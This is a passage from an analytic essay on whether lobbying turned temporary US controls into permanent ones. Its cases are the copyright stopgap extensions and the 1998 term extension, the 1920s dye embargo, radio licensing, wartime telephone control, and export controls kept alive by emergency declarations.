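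By the 1960s this term was short by international standards, as the leading countries of Western Europe protected a work for the author's life plus 50 years. In 1955 Congress authorised a study of the whole copyright system, and in 1961 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended a maximum of 76 years for both existing and new copyrights. The House Judiciary Committee's *Extending the Duration of Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1962) describes an "overwhelming consensus" among witnesses for a substantially longer term.

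A longer copyright term was already expected before Congress passed the first stopgap. But Congress did not think it could revive expired copyrights, and the copyright on a song from 1907 was likely to expire a few years before the new law passed.

### Nine extensions between 1962 and 1974

Each stopgap set a date and extended any renewed copyright due to expire earlier until then. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms* gives the example of a work first copyrighted in October 1907, which was due to enter the public domain in October 1963. All nine acts extended its copyright in turn, so it was still in copyright at the end of 1976.

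| Act approved | Copyrights extended to the end of | Where the general revision stood |
|---|---|---|
| September 1962 | 1965 | Copyright Office still discussing its proposals with a panel of specialists |
| August 1965 | 1967 | House hearings under way |
| November 1967 | 1968 | House had passed a bill, Senate had not |
| July 1968 | 1969 | Stalled in the Senate over cable television |
| 1969 | 1970 | A Senate subcommittee approved a bill that went no further |
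| December 1970 | 1971 | No hope of a law before the session ended |
| November 1971 | 1972 | Senate waiting for federal rules on cable television |
| October 1972 | 1974 | Cable rules finished too late for that session |
| December 1974 | 1976 | Senate had passed a bill, House had not |

The justification for the extensions hardly changed in twelve years. A coming general revision would lengthen every existing copyright, so it seemed unfair to let some expire just before it arrived. In October 1967 the Register, Abraham Kaminstein, told a House subcommittee that he confidently expected the revision to pass in 1968, but it did not pass until 1976. Without that expectation, he might have had misgivings about "going back to the well a third time", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Extending the Duration of Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1967), which IP Mall reproduces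 together with his testimony.

Cable television caused most of the delay. Cable companies relayed broadcasts to paying subscribers, and nobody could agree whether they owed anything to the owners of the programmes. Patry (1994), in *Copyright Law and Practice*, notes that Kaminstein's 1961 report had not mentioned the issue because the industry was so young, yet the dispute all but halted the revision from 1968 to 1972.

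The House tried to keep up pressure for the copyright revision by making the extensions short. Supporters of the first extension asked for protection until the end of 1967 because they expected the revision to take four or five years, but the House committee cut two years from it at the Register's suggestion. In 1968 the acting Librarian of Congress asked for two years because the Supreme Court had just ruled for the cable companies and a quick settlement looked unlikely. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1968) and the later House report both recommended one year, which the House committee thought would better preserve the revision's momentum.

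Short deadlines put little pressure on anyone who expected another extension. In December 1970 Emanuel Celler, chairman of the House committee, told the House that he had warned the Senate there would be no more, and added, "This is the last extension." Within a year his committee had approved the seventh extension, and in September 1972 he submitted the report recommending the eighth.

### Who asked and who objected

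Copyright owners requested the first extension. The Justice Department strongly opposed it, arguing that 56 years of monopoly rewarded authors well enough and that the public had an interest in works becoming free. The Librarian of Congress would not endorse it as drafted, because nothing in it ensured that authors or their heirs would benefit. John Philip Sousa's daughter, who supported the extension, told the committee that she still earned royalties on "The Stars and Stripes Forever", but only from abroad, because the American copyright had expired.

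The House Judiciary Committee's *Extending the Duration of Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1965) records that a Coordinating Committee on Copyright Revision requested the second extension for 15 organisations, including the Authors League, the Motion Picture Association and ASCAP, which collects performance royalties for songwriters and music publishers. The request included a draft of the resolution. By then the Register was in favour, because he was satisfied that authors and their heirs would benefit from the revision.

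The organisations also argued that if Congress did nothing, all the works it had rescued in 1962 would expire together, wasting its earlier effort. This argument became stronger with each extension. The third act affected about 58,000 works. By 1974, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Miscellany* (1974), about 124,000 were due to expire on 31 December, roughly two-thirds of them musical compositions. Without a ninth extension, the expirations postponed over twelve years would all have taken effect at once.

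Representative Robert Kastenmeier concluded in 1971 that he had been wrong to support several earlier extensions. In a dissent printed with the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1971), he called the seventh extension a windfall. The copyrights were at least 56 years old, so nearly all their owners were authors' descendants or people and companies that had bought the rights. The buyers had probably bargained for a renewal term of 28 years but were now getting 37 or 38.

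This is almost the reverse of Tullock's transitional gains trap, in which the buyer of a licence has paid full price for a privilege and loses the money if the privilege ends. These buyers had paid nothing for the extra years. The committee's majority replied that copyright holders now had "a real and reasonable expectancy" that their rights would last until the revision. It used this expectation, which Congress had created with the first six extensions, as a reason for the seventh.

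Three colleagues joined Kastenmeier's dissent in 1972, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1972) and the accompanying House report. In 1974 he was the only member to write against the extension itself. Robert Drinan, who had joined him two years earlier, also filed a dissent, but he objected to the permanent protection for sound recordings and to a new study commission. He supported two more years for old copyrights "as a matter of equity". The committee approved the whole bill by 21 votes to 7. A White House memorandum attributed the Senate's vote of 70 to 1 that September to this bill, but according to both the House Judiciary Committee and Patry, that vote was on the general revision.

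### What the 1976 Act made permanent

President Ford signed the general revision in October 1976, about ten weeks before the ninth stopgap ran out. It gave new works a term of the author's life plus 50 years, and extended renewed copyrights still in force to a total of 75 years. The 1907 work in the Copyright Office's example was therefore protected until the end of 1982 instead of October 1963.

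The stopgaps determined which works received the 75-year term Congress finally chose, but they did not lengthen it, because the 75 years included any years a work had gained from them. Without the stopgaps, roughly 150,000 works would have entered the public domain between 1962 and 1976, and the new Act would not have restored their copyrights. The owners of those works gained the most from the stopgaps, although many of the works may have earned very little. The Librarian of Congress said in 1962 that the works' use and value would need further study.

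In 1962 the Justice Department objected that the extension rested on a "speculative" assumption that Congress would later lengthen the term permanently. If Congress didn't, the department argued, the owners would have received extra years for no reason. Congress later did so, and the temporary measure became permanent, much as its supporters had intended.

### How much of this lobbying explains

The stopgap extensions satisfy the argument's first three premises. They persisted, they gave copyright owners money the owners would otherwise have lost, and the owners lobbied for them.

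The fourth premise, that lobbying caused the extensions, is most plausible for 1962. Copyright owners asked for the extension, and Congress passed a shorter one than they wanted despite the Justice Department's opposition and the Copyright Office's reservations. It is hard to see who else would have pushed for it.

The case that lobbying caused the extensions is weaker from 1965. The Register and the Librarian now wanted them for their own reasons, and Kaminstein called the third one urgent. The committee reports mention no organised opponent with money at stake. With the officials in charge in favour and the revision always expected within a year or two, Congress would probably have kept extending copyrights without much prompting. The stopgaps continued because of the cable dispute, which had nothing to do with how long copyright should last. Copyright owners were a party to that dispute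 and share some responsibility for the delay, but that is different from lobbying for an extension.

Lobbying may have influenced the longer copyright term more through the negotiations over the permanent law than through the nine stopgaps. According to Patry, the interested parties settled the length of the term in 1965, as part of a package that also covered authors' rights to take back what they had sold. They presented the deal to the House and kept to it for the eleven years until the law passed. Even so, the industry did not get everything. In 1974 the Senate dropped a proposed royalty for the public performance of sound recordings because it put the whole bill at risk.

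### The 1998 Act and the case against Disney

The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 added 20 years to almost every copyright. The term became 95 years for older works and works owned by corporations, and the author's life plus 70 years for new works by individuals. The Act had no end date and was not presented as a stopgap, although people often describe it as one more extension in the same series. It is therefore evidence about whether incumbents can obtain longer protection, but not about whether they turn temporary controls into permanent ones.

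The official reason for the 1998 Act was to match European copyright terms. In 1993 the European Union told its members to adopt a term of life plus 70 years, and to protect foreign works for no longer than their home countries did. American works would therefore lose protection in Europe 20 years before European ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Term Extension Act of 1996* (1996), a report on an earlier version of the bill, put foreign sales by American copyright industries at roughly $40 billion in 1994. Marybeth Peters, then the Register of Copyrights, urged Congress to act before it was forced to.

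Critics called the law the Mickey Mouse Protection Act because *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that introduced Mickey Mouse, was due to enter the public domain within a few years. CBS News' 1998 report *Copyright Extension Bill OK'd* credits Disney's lobbyists with leading the fight for the bill. Ten of the 13 initial House sponsors and eight of the 12 Senate sponsors had received campaign contributions from Disney's political action committee. Michael Eisner, Disney's chairman, discussed the bill with Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, in June. Disney gave Lott $1,000 on 16 June, the day he became a co-sponsor.

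These facts are less damning than they look. Disney gave no House sponsor more than $5,000, and it gave $6,000 to Orrin Hatch, the bill's chief Senate sponsor. Time Warner gave some of the same people more, including $10,000 to Hatch. Carlisle (2015), in *The Shocking Truth Behind the Passage of the Sonny Bono Copyright Extension!*, doubts that anyone could buy a majority leader for $1,000. More importantly, these facts include no comparison with members who did not sponsor the bill. Entertainment companies have good reason to give to legislators who deal with copyright or represent California, so Disney might have given to many of these people even without the bill.

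*Who Framed Mickey Mouse?*, by the legal historian Zvi Rosen (2024), argues that critics are wrong to blame Disney for the 1998 Act, because songwriters' heirs and their advocates led the campaign and Disney was one member of a broad coalition. *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen* (Rosen, 2025) traces the campaign to 1993, when songwriters and their families began working through ASCAP. It also finds that Disney was not among the organisations that campaigned for a longer term before the 1976 Act, though the Christian Science church was.

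The timing supports him. The Senate committee had approved a version of the bill by 15 votes to 3 in May 1996, and the House passed its version in March 1998, both before the June meeting with Lott. In between, the main obstacle was the National Restaurant Association, which wanted restaurants and bars to be able to play more music without paying. The bill became law after the association reached a compromise with ASCAP. Disney's lobbying could still have helped in the Senate, and Rosen says it surely did.

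A 1996 Senate committee vote complicates his account. Senator Hank Brown proposed denying the extra years to corporate owners, which would have kept the extension for songwriters' families but not Disney. The committee rejected the proposal 12 to 4, so even if the families led the campaign, senators were also willing to protect the companies.

Rosen's correction changes which incumbents deserve the credit, but lobbying remains part of the explanation. ASCAP and the music publishers had as much to gain from old copyrights as Disney did, and they were better organised. The correction does not show that lobbying was decisive, since the European rule gave Congress a separate reason to extend copyright. The restaurants' concession suggests that organised opponents mattered. The librarians, who asked 54,000 members to call their legislators, won a narrower concession that let libraries and archives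 make some use of works during the last 20 years of copyright.

### What twenty more years are worth

Eric Eldred, who published old books online, challenged the 1998 Act in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. Seventeen economists, among them Kenneth Arrow, Milton Friedman and Roger Noll, filed a brief in the case. They argued that the extra years could do little to encourage anyone to write, because the additional money would arrive decades after the author's death and is therefore worth almost nothing today.

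Suppose a song earns $1,000 a year, its author lives for 30 years after writing it, and the interest rate is 7%. Under the old law, the royalties would last 80 years and be worth about $14,222 on the day the author wrote the song. Under the 1998 Act, they would last 100 years and be worth about $14,269, an increase of $47, or a third of 1%. The extension could not encourage the creation of works that already existed.

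The same arithmetic shows why owners of old works cared so much about an extension. If a song still earns $1,000 a year when its copyright is about to expire, another 20 years are worth about $10,600 to its owner, more than 200 times what they are worth to the new author. An extension limited to new works would have cost the public very little for decades, but it would have given the heirs nothing.

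The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 2003. The economists had a strong argument against one justification for it, that it would encourage new work. Their calculation does not settle the trade argument, because without the Act American owners would have lost 20 years of European royalties. Congress could still have decided that those royalties were not worth 20 more years of payments by Americans.

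### Why there was no further extension

Many people expected copyright owners to lobby for another extension. Rosen quotes a 2013 prediction in the *Washington Post* that a new lobbying push was "almost inevitable". No such push came, and works from 1923 entered the public domain on 1 January 2019. *Steamboat Willie* followed in 2024.

One reason is that the industry had more pressing problems. A separate 1998 law protects online platforms from liability for what their users upload if they remove infringing material when an owner complains. Copyright owners came to think that this left them reporting copies that kept reappearing, and they focused on changing the law. When the Copyright Office asked for comments on the rule in late 2015, it received more than 92,000. Disney had itself put *Steamboat Willie* on YouTube in 2009, where anyone could watch it free.

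The United States also no longer had a foreign standard to catch up with. Carlisle points to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement the United States negotiated in secret with eleven other countries. It would have been a convenient way to commit Congress to longer terms, but the text that leaked in 2015 required only life plus 70 years, which American law already provided.

After the 1998 Act, copyright owners stopped asking for longer terms and the extensions stopped, even though an expiring copyright was still worth as much to its owner as before. This comes close to the most informative test of lobbying, which is to see what happens when incumbents stop defending a protection. It is some evidence that their requests had mattered in 1998. But the argument for matching Europe's longer terms had also disappeared, and the campaign around *Eldred* had made Mickey Mouse a symbol of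 corporate greed. Owners who expected to lose had little reason to ask, so the lack of requests does not show that Congress would have granted another 20 years if asked.

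## Dyes, radio and telephones after the First World War

The copyright stopgaps lasted because Congress kept expecting a permanent law. Something similar had happened forty years earlier with controls on imported dyes. In the same period, the United States also placed radio and the telephone network under temporary controls. Established firms gained from all three, but only the radio control itself became permanent.

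| | Temporary control | How it ended | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyes | Import licences under an emergency law of 1921 | Congress dropped them in September 1922 | Duties based on American prices, until 1980 |
| Radio | A licensing commission with one year's power, 1927 | Congress kept renewing the power, then made it permanent | The Federal Communications Commission |
| Telephones | Federal operation of the network from 1918 | Congress passed a law returning the network at the end of July 1919 | Higher charges and some mergers |

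### Dyes

Before 1914 American dye makers mostly did the final processing of chemicals imported from Germany. Britain's wartime blockade cut off the supply, and in January 1915 the Senate asked the government what dyes textile mills could expect to get. The Department of Commerce replied with *Aniline Color Industry* (1915). The last German dyes to come by ordinary routes arrived that April, according to a history of the industry on LearnChemE, a chemical engineering teaching site.

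The shortage was also a military problem. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026) explains that many of the chemicals used in dyes were also used in medicines and explosives. Germany's first lethal gas, chlorine, was a common by-product of manufacturing.

After the United States entered the war in 1917, the government seized German-owned property, including Bayer's American plant and patents. In April 1919, five months after the fighting stopped, it sold most of the chemical patents to a new private body, the Chemical Foundation, which licensed them to American companies. Those companies were also the Foundation's stockholders, and its president, Francis Garvan, was also the official in charge of seized property. The government later sued to undo the sale and lost in the Supreme Court in 1926.

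The Chemical Foundation defended the arrangement in a 1919 book by Garvan and his predecessor, A. Mitchell Palmer. They argued that Germany had so many trained chemists competing for jobs that manufacturers could hire highly skilled ones very cheaply. This may well have been true, but the argument was about peacetime competition and would have justified protecting American firms for as long as German chemists' wages stayed low.

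Import licensing also began as a war power. The War Trade Board, which had supervised foreign trade during the war, moved into the State Department in the summer of 1919 and continued to decide which German dyes could enter the country. Dye makers and textile manufacturers sat on the committee that advised it. In February 1920 the Senate Finance Committee's *Importation of Coal-Tar Products* recommended a bill to regulate imports of dyes and related chemicals, partly to establish their manufacture in the United States, but the bill never became law.

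The controls instead became part of an emergency tariff meant mainly to help farmers. The Senate Finance Committee's *Emergency Tariff and Antidumping* (1921) reproduces the House bill, whose title promised "temporary duties" on farm products. The law Congress passed in May 1921 also barred foreign dyes unless American makers could not supply enough of them on reasonable terms. People therefore called this restriction, which was to last three months, an embargo.

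Congress had expected to pass a permanent tariff by then. In August the permanent bill was running late, so the Senate Finance Committee's *Emergency Tariff Act and Dye and Chemical Control Act Provisions Extended* (1921) proposed keeping the embargo until January. The Senate passed an extension by 39 votes to 22, according to Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 104*, three days before the embargo would have lapsed. The final version extended the embargo only until 27 November. The Senate Finance Committee's *Extension of the Emergency Tariff Act* (1921) then recommended another extension because the permanent tariff was still not ready, and the embargo was still in force the following summer.

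American dye makers produced 6.6 million pounds of dye worth $2.5 million in 1914, and 46 million pounds worth $57.8 million in 1917. The average value of a pound rose from about 37 cents to $1.26, partly because of general inflation. The blockade caused this growth, and the controls came later. By the armistice the firms owned plants that cheap German dyes could make worthless, so continued protection was worth much more to them than it would have been in 1914. Coate and Morris describe this effect in firms that have adapted to a policy, whereas the dye makers had adapted to a war.

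The industry lobbied hard. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA) was founded in 1921. Its president, Jennifer Abril, writes that the founders wanted to speak with one voice for tariff and trade protection. Officers of the army's Chemical Warfare Service also testified for dye protection in 1919 and 1920, after chemical manufacturers had supported the Service against an army plan to dismantle it.

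The U.S. Senate's *Alleged dye monopoly* contains a special committee's 1922 hearings on spending on propaganda and on lobbies in Washington. The committee printed five letters that Joseph Choate, a lawyer, had sent to a manufacturers' association, the American Dyes Institute, in late 1920. The testimony of Herman Metz, an importer of German dyes, runs to more than 160 pages, though he had an obvious interest in discrediting the manufacturers. The inquiry is good evidence that the manufacturers ran an organised campaign and had organised opponents, but much weaker evidence on whether the campaign changed any votes.

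Whenever Congress considered the embargo as lasting policy, the votes went against it. The House tariff bill of July 1921 ended it, according to Kaplan, an economic historian. A year later the Senate defeated a proposal to extend it for another year, according to a cable in the Evening Star's *American Tariff* (1922). The negotiators who reconciled the two bills restored an embargo, but in September 1922 the House told them to remove it, according to the Congressional Record (1922). The permanent tariff passed without it.

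In exchange, the industry got a less visible benefit that lasted much longer. Customs officers normally calculate a percentage duty on the price of the imported product. For dyes and other coal-tar products that competed with American ones, the 1922 Act required them to use the price of the American product instead.

Suppose an American dye sells for $1 a pound, a similar German dye costs 40 cents, and the duty is 60%. A duty on the German price would be 24 cents, so the import would cost 64 cents. A duty on the American price is 60 cents, so the import costs $1. The American manufacturer can also influence its rival's duty, because each 10 cents it adds to its own price adds 6 cents to the duty.

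Steen's *A Tariff to Dye For* finds that the rates on these chemicals were high even for the period. In 1923 the leading trade association, SOCMA, worked closely with customs officers to apply the new rules in the way that best suited the industry, and it includes this work among the achievements in its own history. American negotiators agreed to abandon the method as part of a trade deal in 1967, but Congress never approved that part, and the method survived until 1980.

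The case that lobbying caused this is fairly good. The industry had organised opponents with money at stake, it pressed for protection before Congress settled the permanent tariff, and the valuation method looks like the sort of detail that Yandle's theory concerns. Defence might justify a high duty or a subsidy for a plant, but it does not require a tax that rises with the American producer's own price. In 1921 the House had wanted American valuation for imports in general, but by the time the Act passed, the coal-tar industry was the main one to have kept it.

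There are two reasons to doubt that lobbying explains the protection of dyes. Steen (2014), in *The American synthetic organic chemicals industry*, argues that intense hostility to Germany helped to hold together the effort to build an American industry. That hostility did not depend on lobbyists. Congress was also raising tariffs on most things in 1922, so dyes would probably have received a high duty anyway. Lobbying therefore explains the unusual method of protection better than the protection itself. It also failed to save the temporary control, which lasted about sixteen months under the emergency law.

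### Radio

The radio emergency arose in peacetime. The Commerce Department licensed radio stations under a 1912 law, and the number of broadcasters passed 500 by the end of 1922. The department ran out of frequencies and stopped issuing licences in 1925. In 1926 a federal court ruled that it could not punish a station, owned by the manufacturer Zenith, for using a frequency the department had not assigned. The Attorney General agreed that the law gave the department no such power, and Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, stopped policing frequencies. Almost 200 new stations went on the air within about seven months, and existing stations changed frequency or increased their power, so listeners in many places heard several stations at once.

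Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created a five-member Federal Radio Commission. The Commission could grant a licence if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". It was to have this power for one year, but Congress renewed the power in 1928 and early 1929, then removed the time limit in December 1929. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over the work in 1934.

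Unlike the dye embargo, the Commission's power would have survived if Congress had done nothing. Under the 1927 Act, most of it would have passed to the Secretary of Commerce, with the Commission hearing appeals. Broadcasting without a licence would still have been illegal. The one-year limit therefore put in doubt only who would license broadcasters.

The largest stations did well under the new system. In May 1928 the Commission told 164 of the more than 600 stations that it would close them unless they could show that they served the public interest. More than 60 disappeared, and many others had to reduce their power. That August it sorted frequencies into clear, regional and local channels. A clear channel gave one powerful station a frequency almost to itself at night, when signals travel furthest. Of 24 clear-channel stations the Commission created, 21 were affiliated with networks,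 companies such as NBC that supplied the same programmes to stations across the country.

These figures do not show that the Commission simply removed small stations to please large ones. It also closed WMBB-WOK, a high-powered station near Chicago that belonged to a radio manufacturer and fought the decision in court until 1932. Network stations tended to have better equipment and longer schedules, so an engineer trying to reduce interference might have preferred them. But a rule that rewards expensive equipment favours owners who already have money, even if that is not its purpose.

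The economist Thomas Hazlett has made the strongest case that incumbents wanted this outcome. His 1990 paper, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats the 1927 Act as a bargain among the major broadcasters, the regulators and advocates of the public interest. In his account, limiting the number of licences made each one valuable, and the three groups shared the benefits. The broadcasters got protection from new competitors, and officials got a say in who could broadcast.

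Hazlett's account holds only if there was another way to stop the interference. His *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* describes the rule in the early 1920s as "first come, first served", meaning that whoever was already using a frequency had priority. In November 1926 an Illinois court protected a Chicago station on roughly this basis. If other courts had followed, a broadcaster could have sued anyone who interfered, much as a landowner can sue a trespasser, and nobody would have needed to judge whether a station deserved to exist.

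The politicians knew about this alternative and rejected it. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, quotes Senator Clarence Dill, the Act's author, as saying that its purpose had always been "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths". It also reports that the National Association of Broadcasters led the lobbying for a commission. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the major station owners supplied the Act's "public interest" wording.

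Hazlett even suspects that Hoover allowed the chaos to develop. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's book quotes Hoover's complaint that legislation was difficult because of "the very success of the voluntary system we had created", which suggests a motive. But Hoover had just lost in court, and the government's chief lawyer had told him that he lacked the authority, so he had a legitimate reason to stop regulating, whatever he privately hoped for.

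The opposing view is that radio needed licensing because the spectrum is physically limited. A second Cato Institute piece recounts that in 1943 the Supreme Court rejected NBC's challenge to the FCC's limits on contracts between networks and stations, reasoning that the spectrum was "simply not large enough" for everybody who wanted to transmit. Hazlett replies that the Court confused a physical limit with the excess demand that appears whenever something valuable is free. Beachfront is also limited, and prices determine who gets the houses there.

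Hazlett seems right that scarcity does not require officials to choose the winners, but somebody must still define who may use which frequency and enforce the answer. In early 1927 nobody was doing so effectively. Congress could have left the matter to the courts, but cases would have taken years, and a station in one state could interfere with listeners in another. The interference explains well why Congress acted in 1927, though the bargain better explains its choice of discretionary licensing. Officials kept comparing rival applicants in hearings until 1981, long after the crisis had passed.

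In a sequel on the 1934 law, Hazlett (2014) tests Ronald Coase's 1959 argument that Congress chose licensing by mistake, because it did not understand that property rights could solve the problem. By 1934 legislators had seen seven years of the Commission's decisions, and they still re-enacted the whole Radio Act, which makes a simple mistake less likely. The re-enactment is weaker evidence for the bargain Hazlett describes, because legislators who thought licensing served the public would also have kept the law.

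The broadcasters' influence had limits as well. They did not get ownership of their frequencies. When Congress renewed the Commission's authority in 1928, it added the Davis Amendment, which required the Commission to divide stations and transmitting power equally among five regions of the country. The large north-eastern stations had little reason to want this. The agency that the industry had helped to create also made the network contract rules that NBC fought up to the Supreme Court.

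Radio is therefore weaker evidence that lobbying made a temporary control permanent than its reputation suggests. Lobbying may well have shaped the original Act, but the renewals are harder to attribute to it, because interference gave Congress a reason to keep some licensor and the alternative on offer was licensing by the Commerce Department. Crediting the broadcasters with the renewals would require evidence that Congress was close to choosing that alternative and that they persuaded it not to.

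### Telephones

The federal takeover of the telephone network had the weakest emergency justification of the three. Congress passed the authorising resolution in July 1918, fifteen months after the country entered the war. Postmaster General Albert Burleson told Congress that government control would keep military secrets from spies and protect the country if telegraph workers went on strike. President Wilson endorsed his request. The economist Douglas Galbi, in Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified the takeover.

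Most of this account comes from *The Wires Go to War*, a detailed history by the legal scholars Janson and Yoo (2013). They show that Burleson had wanted the government to own the telephones since 1913, and that Congress took no action on a permanent takeover in January 1918. The July resolution passed the House 222 to 4 once its supporters had limited it to the war. By law, control would end when the country ratified a peace treaty. Wilson announced the takeover six days after signing the resolution, although he had assured Congress he would use the power only if there was a telegraph strike.

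AT&T then owned the Bell System of local and long-distance lines. Its president, Theodore Vail, feared that the government would keep the property, but he received excellent terms. Burleson left the existing managers in place and later handed daily operations to a board of industry executives. In October 1918 he signed a contract that kept AT&T's dividend at $8 a share, covered its taxes and protected it from losses. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government guaranteed the company's previous rate of return and took on all the risk.

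Four weeks after taking control, Burleson allowed companies to charge $5 to $15 to connect a telephone, a fee AT&T had wanted for years. He called it a war measure to save labour and materials. When the war ended, he cut the fee to $3.50 but kept it, now justifying it on commercial grounds. In December, after persistent lobbying by Vail, he raised long-distance rates by 20%, worth about $10 million to AT&T. Together with an increase in local rates, the changes came to roughly $50 million.

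The companies had a case for higher rates. AT&T's payroll had risen from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper had doubled by 1917. Even with the rate increases, the network lost money, and the Treasury paid AT&T about $9 million to cover its share of the losses.

But federal control helped the companies get around the state commissions that normally set rates. Ten states obtained court orders against $16 million of the increases. In June 1919 the Supreme Court overturned the orders 8 to 1, holding that the war power allowed the federal government to set even local rates.

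Burleson also wanted a single national telephone system. He ordered companies to draw up merger plans wherever the public wanted a merger, and approved 34 mergers between competing companies. This suited Vail, who had long argued for a single system. In 1913 AT&T had promised the Justice Department that it would stop buying its direct competitors, and the number of telephone lines it bought had then fallen for several years.

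Some officials tried to make federal control permanent. A document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* argues that the cost of buying the network need not be an obstacle, because the government could keep leasing it. In December 1918 a House committee chairman introduced a resolution telling Burleson to negotiate a purchase, but by January a majority of the committee wanted to return the lines at the end of the year.

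Almost everyone else came to agree. State regulators had lost their power over rates, unions had found the government a harder employer than the companies, and customers were paying more. In May 1919 Vail and the head of the association of independent companies asked Congress to return their property, and the companies began a full lobbying campaign. Congress passed the law in June, Wilson signed it in July, and federal control ended on 31 July 1919, a year after it began. Under the original resolution it could have lasted until late 1921, because the Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles and the country made a separate peace with Germany.

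AT&T lobbied for the temporary control to end even though it guaranteed the company a profit. The guarantee depended on Burleson's decisions, and the company risked losing its whole business to a permanent takeover. It could also expect to keep much of what it had gained once the control ended. The law that returned the network allowed the higher rates to continue for up to four months, which gave the companies time to make their case to the state commissions. Janson and Yoo find that AT&T ended the period of control with higher, standardised rates and kept its connection charge.

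The charge is a clear case of a residue, because it began as an explicit war measure and outlived both the war and federal control. It is less clear how much the takeover strengthened AT&T's hold on the market. AT&T's share of telephones rose from below half in 1907 to 80% by 1934, and Janson and Yoo argue that historians have overlooked Burleson's part in the change. The number of lines AT&T bought did jump in 1918.

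But it had started to rise in 1917, after the independent companies themselves proposed a way to relax the 1913 promise, and it fell again once federal control ended. The larger change came in 1921, when Congress freed telephone mergers from antitrust law at the independents' request. The federal takeover probably accelerated a consolidation that many of AT&T's competitors already wanted. Without it, AT&T would probably still have regained most of its dominance, perhaps a few years later.

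Contrary to Burleson's intentions, the episode also hurt later proposals for public ownership of the telephones. These returned during the 1920s but never won much support, partly because people remembered the higher bills.

### Ranking the three cases

Dyes provide the best evidence that lobbying prolonged protection that began under a temporary control. Despite real opposition, the manufacturers obtained a rule that neither the war nor the general rise in tariffs explains. Even so, this rule replaced the original control, which Congress had refused to continue.

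Radio comes second. The lobbying for the 1927 Act is well documented, but the need to prevent interference could explain the renewals. Its rank could rise or fall with new evidence, such as a record of what broadcasters told Congress in 1928 and 1929 about returning the power to the Commerce Department.

Congress ended government control of the telephones at the companies' request, against the wishes of the official in charge. The unions, the state regulators and many customers also wanted it to end, so the companies' influence may not have been decisive. The lobbying that had a lasting effect was Vail's campaign for higher rates, which he directed at the Postmaster General, who could grant them without a vote in Congress.

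## Export controls, invention secrecy and the role of agencies and deadlock

Dye makers, broadcasters and AT&T all gained something from the controls on their industries. Export controls, by contrast, mostly hurt the firms they bind, because a company that needs a licence to sell abroad may lose the sale to a foreign rival that doesn't. Yet the United States has licensed exports since 1940, mostly under laws that Congress wrote to expire.

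### From wartime licensing to the 1949 Act

In July 1940 Congress let the president restrict exports of munitions, machine tools and other goods that American rearmament might need. The power was due to end in June 1942, but Congress extended it through the war and several times afterwards. By then officials worried that foreign buyers would deplete the country's supply of scarce goods and push up prices.

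The Export Control Act of 1949 was also temporary and was due to expire in June 1951. It allowed controls for reasons of short supply, foreign policy and national security. The Cold War continued after the shortages faded, and Congress renewed the Act every two to four years until 1969.

Some firms gained from the short-supply controls, because keeping a raw material in the country makes it cheaper for manufacturers who buy it. Leather and shoe manufacturers, for example, wanted limits on cattle hide exports in 1966. But these controls came and went, while the licensing of machinery and technology that might help the Soviet bloc lasted. The American firms affected by that licensing were mostly sellers.

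The 1969 and 1979 laws that replaced the 1949 Act also had end dates, and Congress sometimes failed to renew them in time. When the 1969 Act lapsed temporarily in 1972, 1974 and 1976, presidents kept the export regulations in force under a First World War law, relying on the emergency that President Truman had declared over Korea in December 1950. A federal appeals court accepted this in 1982, when it upheld convictions for sending laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a licence.

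### How an emergency replaced the statute

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly because presidents were still using declarations as old as Truman's. A president who wants emergency powers must now declare an emergency and name the laws that supply them. For export controls, that law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers only "unusual and extraordinary" threats that come largely from abroad. To extend the emergency, the president must publish a continuation notice in the 90 days before each anniversary of the declaration and send it to Congress.

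The export regulations soon came to depend on this procedure. The Brennan Center lists six emergencies with the title "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Presidents declared them when the 1979 Act had expired or was about to expire.

| Emergency declared | Ended | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | December 1983 | Congress briefly extended the Act |
| March 1984 | July 1985 | Congress renewed the Act |
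| September 1990 | September 1993 | Congress had revived the Act until mid-1994 |
| June 1994 | August 1994 | The next emergency replaced it |
| August 1994 | April 2001 | Congress had revived the Act until August 2001 |
| August 2001 | Still in force | |

One of these emergencies was in force for about 28 of the 35 years between October 1983 and August 2018, when Congress passed a new law.

Congress can end an emergency only with difficulty. The 1976 Act originally let Congress do this by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use such resolutions to overturn executive decisions, and in 1985 Congress changed the procedure so that the resolution goes to the president, who can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, so 34 senators can keep an emergency in force against the other 66, which is formal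 entrenchment in Levinson and Sachs's sense. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency at the southern border, President Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override him.

The Act also requires each house to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but neither house voted on ending one until 2019. The president's yearly deadline is not very strict either. According to the Brennan Center, a 1995 emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because President Obama had issued the previous notice early and President Trump issued the next one late. The Center still lists that emergency as in force.

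The president can continue an emergency with little justification. In November 2026 President Trump continued the 1979 Iran emergency into its 48th year. The reasons he gave in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) were that relations had not returned to normal and that the two countries were still carrying out their January 1981 agreements.

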